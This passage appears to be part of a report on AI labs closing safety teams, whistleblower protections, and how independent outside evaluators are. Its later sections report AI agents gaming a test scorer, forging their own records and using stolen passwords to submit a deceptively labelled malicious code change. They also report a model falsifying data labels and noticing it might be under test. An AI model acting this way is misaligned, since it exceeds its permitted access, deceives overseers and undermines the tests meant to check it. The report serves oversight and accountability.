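| OpenAI: Mission Alignment | February 2026 | 7 | Not clear | Staff moved to other teams |

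Meta set up its Responsible Innovation team in 2018 to look for possible harms in products such as Facebook and Instagram, but later closed it. GamesIndustry.biz's *Meta disbands Responsible Innovation team* reported that the company still supported the team's goals but preferred teams for particular issues. Money was probably a factor too. Meta had just reported its first fall in revenue since going public (Taylor, 2022, *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*). The company did not guarantee everyone on the team a new job, but six months later it said that most of them still worked there, now directly with product teams (Bove, 2023, *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*).

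Twitter's ethics team audited the company's algorithms for bias. Twitter stopped using an automatic photo-cropping tool after the team found evidence of racial bias in it, Gizmodo (2022) reported. Days after Elon Musk bought the company, it dismissed all but one of the team's 18 members, according to a Washington Post article republished by Prasashan. Twitter was dismissing about half of its staff at the time and told employees that it needed to put the company "on a healthy path". But the ethics team lost 94% of its members, so the new owner evidently valued it less than most other teams. Twitter did not tell Gizmodo whether the work would continue.

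The clearest evidence that commercial pressure closed a team comes from Microsoft. In October 2022 it cut its Ethics and Society team to about seven people and transferred most of the others. Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting at which John Montgomery, a vice president, explained the cuts to the team, and reported on it in *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. Montgomery said the chief executive and the chief technology officer were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's models to customers "at a very high speed". When an employee asked him to reconsider, he refused because "the pressures remain the same". He said the team was not going away but "evolving", with more of its work moving into product teams. Microsoft closed the team five months later. The company says that fewer than ten people lost their jobs. It kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes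 the company's principles.

OpenAI closed its Superalignment team within days of the resignations of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman and Greg Brockman responded that OpenAI would put much more emphasis on testing the models it was developing than on theories about how to make future ones safe. OpenAI therefore probably reduced part of the team's research on purpose. Many safety researchers also left the company instead of moving to other teams. Fortune (2024) reported that about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left in the months up to August 2024.

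OpenAI's AGI Readiness team studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. When its leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024, OpenAI moved the team's economists under its new chief economist and divided the rest among other teams, as ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI* reported. One member, Rosie Campbell, testified in May 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she said that staff could look for other jobs at the company, but she left because she saw none that would let her continue the work she wanted to do. Musk's lawyers called her to testify, and Musk runs a competing company, but her account fits what OpenAI did with the team.

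OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, which promoted the company's stated aim of making AGI benefit all of humanity, lasted less than 18 months. Platformer reported in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* that the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist". Çıtak (2026) wrote in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* that the company was then spreading its safety and mission work across research and product teams.

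OpenAI has disputed the report that it later also disbanded its Preparedness team. That team tests models for catastrophic risks, so its work matters more to release decisions than that of any team in the table. The tests have continued.

### The promise to Superalignment

When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". (Compute is the computing power that AI researchers need for most of their experiments.) Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to this. They said that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. According to Tech Brew, a later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at about 1% to 2%,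 on the company's oldest hardware.

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. The reported share is far below the first two readings but fits the third. OpenAI closed the team after about ten months, long before the fourth year, when it might have made up the difference. Because the promise had no schedule, the team could not prove in any quarter that OpenAI was breaking it. Mark Chen's 2026 figure for the computing power OpenAI had moved from training to safety is also hard to check, because outsiders do not know what the company counts as safety work.

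Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, in which Sutskever took part. Another said the team had been short of chips from the start. If so, the shortage did not begin as a punishment, although Sutskever's absence after November left the team without the one member who had enough influence to argue for more. Most research teams at AI companies probably want more chips than they get, so it would help to know how often OpenAI refused other teams' requests.

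The team did publish some research, including experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one. Kahn's source said the lack of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

### Are such staff more effective in product teams?

Ethics specialists who work alongside a product's designers can raise problems while they are still easy to fix and explain what a company's principles mean for a particular feature. A former member of Microsoft's ethics team told Platformer that product staff would read the principles and say, "I don't know how this applies." Even Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's ethics team until Musk dismissed her, thought closer integration with product teams could help if companies were serious about it.

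A separate team can also fail to change a product. In 2022 Microsoft's ethics team warned that Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions, could imitate an artist's style so closely that its images were almost indistinguishable from the originals. The team could only advise, and it suggested blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace for their work. Employees say Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in several countries. Microsoft says it modified the tool to address the team's concerns. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft made other changes.

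Even so, the argument for moving ethics staff into product teams is weaker than the companies suggest. Montgomery told Microsoft's staff that they were moving because the company wanted to release products faster, which is different from wanting better ethics work. Staff who move may also report to managers whose success depends on launching the product. The accounting experiments described earlier suggest that this would affect their judgement even if nobody pressured them.

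Some work also has no natural place in a product team, such as research on controlling AI that does not exist yet, or on what happens if a few companies control most of the world's AI, which was one of AGI Readiness's concerns. Reassignment can end the work even when the people stay at the company. When Twitch, Amazon's live-streaming service, laid off its small responsible AI team in March 2023, it moved other employees who had worked on the same problems to different topics, a former member told The Washington Post.

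A proper test would compare how many people did this work full-time before and after a reorganisation, and how often their advice changed or delayed a launch. Microsoft told Bove that it had "hundreds" of people working on AI ethics, but that figure could include people who spend an hour a week on it. Product teams are probably a good place for advice on design, but they are a poor place for judging whether a product is safe enough to release, since that may require telling one's own manager to miss a deadline. A company that closes its central team to put more people into product teams gets more advice but loses some of its independent judgement.

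### What ethics staff told researchers

Two studies describe this work through interviews with people who did it. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews in late 2019 with 26 people at 19 organisations. Chowdhury, who later joined Twitter, was one of the researchers. The interviewees included engineers, lawyers and product managers, and 21 were in the United States. More than half worked on AI ethics by themselves rather than in a team, and 11 volunteered for it on top of their normal jobs.

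For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people. Of these, 21 had a connection to AI ethics and four worked on machine learning more generally. The companies ranged in size from about 6,000 employees to hundreds of thousands. One of the researchers worked at Google.

In both studies, staff had little formal authority. Several of Rakova's interviewees said that colleagues listened to their concerns because the interviewees were senior. A less senior data scientist said they saw ethical problems but had trouble getting managers and the responsible AI team to discuss them. Ali and colleagues found that product teams were usually friendly and said they wanted to help. But the ethics staff lacked support from leadership, and recommendations that would delay a launch were at risk of being ignored. Independence does not necessarily solve this problem.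 Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of people who audit algorithms had made recommendations that nobody carried out.

Companies' measures of success made ethics work harder, partly because prevented harms are difficult to count. Rakova's interviewees most commonly said that their employers judged them on work that brought in revenue. Those in product teams often had to describe their results in terms of clicks, new users or how many customers left, which is another reason to doubt that product teams are the best place for ethics staff. Some argued that fixing a problem before launch costs less than fixing it afterwards. That argument works for harms that would embarrass the company, but not for harms to strangers that never become public.

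Frequent reorganisation was a third obstacle in Ali's study. Ethics staff who cannot give orders rely on knowing whom to ask and on being trusted, and they lose much of this when the company moves them. Even a well-meant reorganisation to bring them closer to products can therefore weaken them for a while.

The staff also took personal risks. Rakova and colleagues found that some volunteers had risked their careers to investigate possible bias in models about to go into use. Many interviewees said the subject could be "taboo" at work, a few described stress, and some had left their organisations by October 2020. Ali and colleagues concluded that people took great personal risk by raising ethical problems, particularly if they came from marginalised groups. Neither study measured how often companies punished anyone, so the findings concern the risks staff perceived.

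Rakova and colleagues held a workshop where several groups proposed a power to stop an AI system regardless of any other consideration. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no such power, although its members are far more senior than most of the people in these studies.

Both samples are small and non-random. Rakova and colleagues found interviewees partly through other interviewees, who may have recommended people with similar experiences. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and some of those who refused cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. The study understates the risk if the most frightened people refused, but overstates it if people with grievances were keener to talk. The interviews also took place before the recent race to release ever more capable models, and they covered ethics work in general rather than tests for catastrophic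 risks. Still, the finding about launches matches what happened at OpenAI in 2026, when executives responded to a warning about monitoring by citing release dates.

### How much is known about chilling effects

A chilling effect is hard to observe because it consists of things people don't say. The most direct evidence is a few individual statements, such as Amir Yazdanbakhsh's message at Google and what the three researchers dismissed by OpenAI said about their former colleagues' fears. Yazdanbakhsh wrote his message nine months before Google dismissed Satrajit Chatterjee, so his fear of retaliation cannot have come from that dismissal.

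Kahn's sources would talk only anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their shares or both. OpenAI's exit contracts at the time allowed it to take back shares that departing employees had already earned if they criticised the company. Altman said he had not known about this clause and OpenAI had never used it. The contract could keep people quiet even if the company had never dismissed anyone for speaking, so the sources' insistence on anonymity is not clear evidence that dismissals had a chilling effect. The same is true of the people who declined Ali's interviews because of non-disclosure agreements.

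Fear of dismissal can also make people speak sooner. Syme reports in *Twitter's team focused on ethics rushed to publish research papers* that the team hurried to publish its research in the weeks before Musk took over because it expected him to close the team. After several well-known dismissals and the closure of three teams, 394 OpenAI employees signed the July 2026 letter on pacing, though objecting alone to a particular release would take more courage.

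To measure how a dismissal or closure affects whether staff speak up, a company could compare the number of concerns they raised internally in the months before and after. A drop could also mean there were fewer problems, so the company would also need an anonymous survey, run by an outside party, asking employees whether they had recently kept a safety concern to themselves and why.

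## How is retaliation proved, and what protection do staff have?

To decide whether a dismissal was retaliation, a court has to judge what would have happened if the employee had not raised the concern. Nobody can observe that, so the result often depends on which side has to prove it and how convincingly.

The employee also needs a law that covers the concern, and until recently many AI staff had none. California has protected some of them since January 2026, and since August 2026 the European Union has protected people who report breaches of its AI Act. A bill to protect AI staff throughout the United States had not become law by early December.

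### The legal tests

Under the stricter of the two main tests, but-for cause, the employee must prove that the company would have kept them if they had not raised the concern. In most civil cases, they must prove this by a "preponderance of the evidence", which means more likely than not. In 2013 the US Supreme Court applied the but-for test to claims that an employer punished someone for complaining about discrimination. Margaret Mitchell's lawyers accused Google of this kind of retaliation.

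A dismissal can have more than one but-for cause. If Leopold Aschenbrenner's account is right, the document he shared and his security memo were probably both but-for causes of his dismissal, since OpenAI might well have kept him if either had been missing.

Under the other test, the employee only has to prove that the concern was a contributing factor, meaning that it played some part in the decision. The company must then prove that it would have dismissed the employee anyway, by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than more likely than not. Both tests consider whether the dismissal would have happened without the concern, but under this one the company has the burden of proof on that question.

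The U.S. Supreme Court's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024) concerned an employee whose position resembled that of an AI company's evaluator. Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for customers of the bank UBS, and he had to certify that his reports were independent and reflected his own views. Two leaders of the bank's trading desk pressed him to make the reports more supportive of their business. He told his supervisor, who told him not to alienate the desk. Soon after giving Murray a strong performance review, the supervisor recommended removing him from his post, and UBS dismissed him.

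Murray sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud or breaches of securities law. The jury applied the contributing-factor test and found in his favour. An appeals court overturned the verdict because the judge had not told the jury that Murray also had to prove "retaliatory intent", meaning something like hostility towards him for reporting. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement.

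The extra requirement to prove retaliatory intent could have defeated Murray's claim even if his complaint had led to his dismissal, because UBS argued that he had no evidence of hostility. According to Employment Law Worldview's *U.S. Supreme Court Holds SOX Whistleblowers Not Required to Show Retaliatory Intent*, the court held that his claim would succeed even if UBS had moved him out because it thought he would be happier in a job without certification duties. An AI company's managers might similarly dismiss a persistent critic without ill will, because they believe the critic would be happier elsewhere.

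UBS and its supporters objected that innocent employers would be liable for legitimate decisions. The court replied that the second stage of the test protects such employers, since a company can win by proving it would have done the same to an identical employee who had not reported anything. It accepted that the test favours employees, but said Congress had chosen it for that reason.

The same test appears in about a dozen other federal whistleblower laws, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Reverses Second Circuit in Favor of Whistleblower Plaintiff* (2024). Cases under it can still take years. In February 2025, thirteen years after Murray's dismissal, the appeals court threw out the verdict again, this time because of how the judge had explained "contributing factor" to the jury.

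### An employee who raised a concern and broke a rule

Suppose a safety researcher tells her manager that a model's bioweapons tests were too weak. A month later, the company discovers that she emailed a confidential document to a friend at another firm, and fires her. She admits sending it, and the company admits it knew about her concern.

Suppose also that, among people who broke this rule, the company has dismissed 30% of those who had not raised a concern and 50% of those who had. If the two groups are otherwise alike, 30 of every 50 people dismissed after raising a concern would have been dismissed even if they had not raised one, so the chance that she would have been is 60%.

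She loses under the but-for test, because her concern probably made no difference. Under the contributing-factor test, she must first show that the concern played some part in her dismissal, perhaps with an e-mail in which her manager complains about it. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Courts do not put a number on that standard, but if it means a probability of about 75%, the company fails to meet it and she wins.

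The result depends on how differently the company treats the two groups:

| Dismissed without having raised a concern | Dismissed after raising one | Chance she would have lost her job anyway | But-for test | Contributing-factor test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 33% | She wins | She wins |
| 30% | 50% | 60% | She loses | She wins, if she shows the concern played a part |
| 30% | 35% | 86% | She loses | She loses |

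Such figures are rarely available in real cases. A company may have caught only a handful of people leaking, and some leaks are much worse than others. Courts look instead at the timing, what managers wrote, whether the company followed its usual procedure and whether its explanation has changed. Most of this evidence is in the company's files, which is a good reason to make the company prove its side.

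How the company found the e-mail matters too. If managers searched her account because she had raised the concern, a colleague who sent the same document but had raised no concern would probably not have been caught. Even though her breach was real, raising the concern would have led to her dismissal. Mikita Balesni claims that OpenAI's reasons were a pretext, which raises the same possibility.

If she sent the document to a regulator, sending it was both the breach and the report. If the law protects that report, the company cannot use the breach as a separate reason to dismiss her. Whether the law protects it depends on what she reported and to whom.

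### Dangers that break no law

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report violations of the law, but many of the practices that worry AI safety staff are legal. A company could release a model after a hurried test, or run hundreds of agents without monitoring them, and break no law. An employee who objected would have little protection, however serious the danger.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes this gap in California, where several leading AI companies are based. The state's general whistleblower law protects employees in every industry, but only if they have reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a violation. It also excludes contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test their models. New York's broader law protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

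No general federal law fills the gap. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings about substantial and specific dangers, but only for government employees. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) conclude that it is unclear whether any law would have protected a hypothetical OpenAI employee who foresaw the attack on Hugging Face and warned a government body.

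Sarbanes-Oxley protects staff who report a danger only if the danger also matters to investors. It already applies to Google's parent company and would apply to OpenAI and Anthropic once they were listed. A researcher who reported that executives had misled shareholders about a safety test might then have a claim, but one who reported only that the test was bad probably would not.

### OpenAI's exit contracts and the "Right to Warn" letter

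A company can also discourage criticism by contract. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, it asked him to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. He refused, even though he risked losing shares he had already earned, worth nearly $2 million according to Sayidali and colleagues.

Companies often pay departing staff extra to promise silence, but at OpenAI, staff who refused could lose years of income. Vox revealed the terms in May 2024 and reported that people who signed could not acknowledge that the agreement existed. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a former employee was silent by choice.

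Publicity, rather than a court or regulator, forced OpenAI to give way within days. It told former employees that it would not cancel their earned shares. It also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit contract and released former staff from it, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them. Former staff still had to keep the company's confidential information secret.

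In June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough because many of the risks were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

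1. not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or use people's earned shares to punish it;
2. to provide an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
3. to let staff discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
4. not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

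The fourth is the most difficult for a company to accept, because the employee decides when the other channels have failed.

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, about OpenAI's contracts. They alleged that OpenAI had made staff give up their right to the rewards that the SEC pays whistleblowers and get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. An SEC rule forbids companies from obstructing people who want to report possible securities violations to the agency, including through confidentiality agreements. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected such reports and that it had already changed its exit contracts.

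The rule protects communication with the SEC about securities law. Even if the complaint was right, the rule would not have helped Kokotajlo warn the public about a dangerous model, which he wanted to be free to do.

### California's SB 53

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and its whistleblower section took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

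SB 53 gives the broadest protection to "covered employees", defined in the text reproduced by FindLaw as those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and harm after someone steals one. The Institute for Law & AI thinks that most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but a court could limit the definition to those who work on catastrophic risks. Employees may not know which reading applies until after they are dismissed.

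A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but does not have to be right. However, catastrophic risk is defined narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping its developer's or user's control.

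A danger to 49 people therefore does not count, nor does one that could kill hundreds in separate incidents. The institute notes that a cyberattack directed by a human is also excluded, whatever its scale. It fears that people will keep quiet because they cannot estimate how many victims there could be.

All employees, covered or not, can report violations of SB 53 itself, which may prove more useful. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. An employee who reports that the company skipped a test promised in its framework is therefore reporting a breach of the law. This protection is weaker when the framework is vague, because it is then harder to show that the company broke it.

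It is unclear whether SB 53 protected the two OpenAI employees who warned executives about monitoring before the Hugging Face attack. It did if the lack of monitoring violated OpenAI's published framework. Otherwise, they would have needed to be covered employees with reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe, and the attack that followed is not known to have injured anyone or caused damage on that scale.

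SB 53 also protects covered employees only when they report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. It does not mention journalists or outside researchers, so Tomek Korbak's and Balesni's contacts with outside safety organisations would not count as protected reports, whatever they discussed.

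Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send the person who made the report a monthly update, and share reports and responses every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. This could stop executives from keeping a warning from the board. Employees need only good faith to use the channel, but they need "reasonable cause", a stricter condition, to be protected from retaliation. If the company discovers who sent a sincere but poorly founded report, that person may have no claim.

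In court, SB 53 applies the contributing-factor test and shifts the burden of proof as in *Murray*. Employees who win can recover their legal fees. A judge can also issue a temporary order while the case continues, but the text on FindLaw requires the judge to consider the "chilling effect on other covered employees" first. Such an order could help the remaining staff more than damages awarded several years later. The company can still discipline or dismiss someone for conduct unrelated to the retaliation claim.

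The official penalty for retaliation is $10,000 per violation, about what OpenAI takes in every eight seconds at its 2026 revenue. Damages could be much larger, but the employee has to sue for them. The institute also points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law. So even if an employee reports such a danger and keeps their job, the state might be unable to do anything about it.

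San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reported that the law's final text left out many job roles that earlier drafts had protected. Legislators also removed third-party auditing, which could have revealed problems without an employee having to come forward.

### Protection in the European Union

The European Commission's AI Office opened a reporting channel for the AI Act in November 2025, Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) reported. Anyone with a professional connection to a developer of general-purpose AI models can use it. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, they can stay anonymous while they write in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Within three months, or six in exceptional cases, the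 office should report back on what it has done.

At first, confidentiality was the main protection for people who used the channel. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains that the EU's Whistleblower Directive did not automatically protect reports about the AI Act until 2 August 2026, although some reports on product safety, privacy or information security already qualified. Since then, an employer in the EU that retaliates against someone for reporting a breach of the AI Act can face a claim under the national laws that implement the directive.

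The directive covers more people than SB 53. Koivula and Koch list contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers as well as employees. The directive also makes retaliation easier to prove. Once a person shows that they made a report and then suffered harm at work, the court presumes retaliation and the employer has to justify its action. The person does not first have to show that the report contributed to the decision.

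People can report inside the company or to the authorities. In some circumstances they can also go public, for example if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public or if the authorities have failed to act in time. This is close to the fourth request in the "Right to Warn" letter.

The directive still protects reports of danger only if they also report a breach of the law. The AI Act narrows this gap by requiring developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a known danger may itself be a breach. Working outside the EU is probably a bigger obstacle. An engineer in San Francisco may be able to use the AI Office's channel but, if fired, is unlikely to be able to sue an American employer in a European court.

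### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill before the US Congress, would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to threaten a minimum number of deaths. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025 with five senators from both parties.

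The bill separately protects reports of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI. Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board was about such lapses. People could report to a regulator, the attorney general, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress, or someone at the company with the power to deal with the problem. The list, like SB 53's, leaves out journalists and outside researchers.

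A dismissed employee would first complain to the Department of Labor, which would use the contributing-factor test from *Murray*. If the department had not decided within 180 days, the employee could go to a federal court and ask for a jury. An employee who won would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs. No contract could take these rights away, and a company could not force an employee into arbitration first. Arbitration is usually private, so this rule would also help outsiders learn what happened.

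The hypothetical researcher with the confidential document would have a reasonable chance of winning under this bill, judging by the rules of *Murray*. She would not need to show that weak bioweapons tests could kill more than 50 people. But the bill protects only a "lawful act", and it would not excuse her for sending the document to a friend.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a campaign group founded by Karl Koch, wants Congress to go further. It proposes banning contracts that discourage reporting, on the model of the SEC's rule, and letting courts issue orders before a case ends. It would also protect people who go public when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. Koch co-wrote both the article by Sayidali and colleagues and the overview of the EU rules, so these sources reflect the same point of view.

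The bill has wide support but has made little progress. Grassley's office announced in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups had written to the committee responsible for it. As of May 2026, BillTrack50 listed no action since the bill was sent to that committee a year earlier. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A broader draft law, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower protections.

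The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. Its announcement does not mention AI or whistleblowers, so it does not show whether the amendment survived. Even safety campaigners did not make whistleblower protection their main priority. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups demanded binding safety standards and independent audits as a minimum, and listed whistleblower protection among other measures that deserved attention.

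The three sets of rules compare as follows:

| | California's SB 53 | EU directive and AI Act | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | In force for AI Act reports since August 2026 | Not law |
| Who is protected | Safety staff for catastrophic risks; all employees for violations | Employees, contractors, suppliers, applicants, former workers | Present and former employees and contractors |
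| Dangers that break no law | Only above 50 casualties or $1 billion | Not as such | Yes, if substantial and specific |
| Going public | Not protected | Protected in some circumstances | Not protected |
| What the employee must prove first | The report contributed to the punishment | They made a report and suffered harm | The report contributed to the punishment |

### The employers' case

AI companies have good reasons to control what their staff disclose. A training method can be worth billions of dollars while rivals don't know it, and a company cannot recover a secret once it is out. Spying is also a threat. In 2024, US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working with Chinese companies. Safety staff are often the first to argue for tighter security, since a stolen model would lack its developer's safeguards.

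A company also has to be able to dismiss people who leak. If raising a concern protected an employee from any dismissal, someone who expected to lose their job could raise one as a precaution. The contributing-factor test adds to this worry because a company might have to meet a high standard of proof to justify a sound dismissal several years later. Managers might then tolerate misconduct by anyone who had ever complained. A company can reduce this risk by applying its rules equally to everyone and recording its reasons for each dismissal at the time.

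The need for secrecy is a much stronger argument against publishing a model's design than against sending it to a regulator in confidence. Publishing gives the design to every competitor and foreign government, which a confidential report does not do if the regulator can keep it safe. US trade secret law has made this distinction since 2016, giving immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. Like older whistleblower laws, the immunity does not cover reports of dangers that break no law.

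Conversations with outside safety researchers are harder to classify. They are less risky than publication, but the researchers have no official duty of secrecy and may work with competitors. A company can reasonably require advance approval for these conversations, but an employee who talks to an outside evaluator as part of the job currently has little legal protection if the company later decides they said too much.

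## Can outside evaluators remove the conflict of interest?

Outside evaluators can reduce the conflict of interest, but they cannot remove it while the company decides whether to release the model. In the earlier example of a model with a 5% chance of causing a disaster, the company could have gone ahead with a profitable but harmful release even after a perfectly accurate outside assessment.

Outside evaluators can make it harder for a company to believe or publish a risk estimate that is too low. How well they do this depends partly on how independent they are.

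### Five ways to depend on the company

A company may choose its outside evaluator, pay it, limit what it sees, control what it publishes, or stop working with it afterwards. An evaluator can be independent in some of these respects but not others.

The choice of assessor can distort a result even if every assessor is honest. Suppose the true chance that a model is dangerous is 5%, and five assessors with different methods would estimate it at 3%, 4%, 5%, 6% and 7%. An assessor picked at random will be right on average, but a company that knows their methods can pick the most lenient and get 3%. A company may also have a say over which individuals do the work. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce, OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends to assess the company's safety tests. It is reasonable for OpenAI to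 screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest, but outsiders cannot easily check that it rejects people only for those reasons.

METR, also a nonprofit, avoids the most obvious financial tie by not taking payment from the companies it assesses. But an assessor that might sell itself to the company it assesses has a much larger financial interest than one that only receives a fee. Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, is assessing OpenAI's training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

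Limited access can prevent even an otherwise independent evaluator from reaching a conclusion. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of OpenAI's Astra. The model falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41% to 51% of samples, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test, and a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. Given this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

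Control over publication can be just as important. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, but readers did not know whether OpenAI had used its veto.

The power to drop an assessor can affect the other four powers, because an assessor that expects to need the company's permission again next year has a reason to accept a narrow scope or gentler wording this year.

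### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face led to the most thoroughly documented outside investigation so far. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report, and describes the terms of the work as well as the findings. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. Redwood therefore strengthened METR's team but did not give a separate opinion.

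On 29 July, OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions the agents had, how they reasoned and whether they tried to hide their actions. The three investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for six days in total. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

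On the first two visits, the evaluators worked with about 285 records of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. METR noted in its drafts that this set was incomplete. OpenAI then provided 1,196 records, including some from the first set, by searching for agents that had used the main message board. METR checked this larger set by randomly sampling 100 messages from the board and looking for the agent that had written each one. It estimated that the agents in its records were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. Checking a company's records against a separate source, as METR did with the board, is a good way for an outsider to test whether the company has handed over enough.

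METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked more than to steal the answers. Many worked from the false premise that the scorer would check their records for cheating, and looked for ways to falsify them. About 7% of the records contained small forgeries, which were apparently experiments. METR did not find an agent that had successfully erased the evidence of its actions, but could not rule it out.

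Many of the records were millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators delegated much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen passwords to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the agent summarising this did not make clear that the proposal was deceptive. METR noticed no outright lies but was not confident that it would have caught them.

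METR also couldn't run new tests on the internal model that did most of the damage, which OpenAI said it had withdrawn from its own researchers too. METR couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly and had to ask for data. But OpenAI supplied more data on several occasions, and nine of its researchers answered questions in some depth.

OpenAI could redact anything that was not public, except the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. The published version states on its first page that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. OpenAI also commented on matters other than redaction, and METR adjusted some of the emphasis and tone in response.

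In a footnote, METR writes that it depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that the investigators knew they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its substantive conclusions. It deserves credit for disclosing the pressure, but in the valuation experiment described earlier, people noticed only a small fraction of their own bias. If an unpaid assessor with a good reputation feels this pressure, assessors paid by the company probably feel it more.

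### The complaints from Congress

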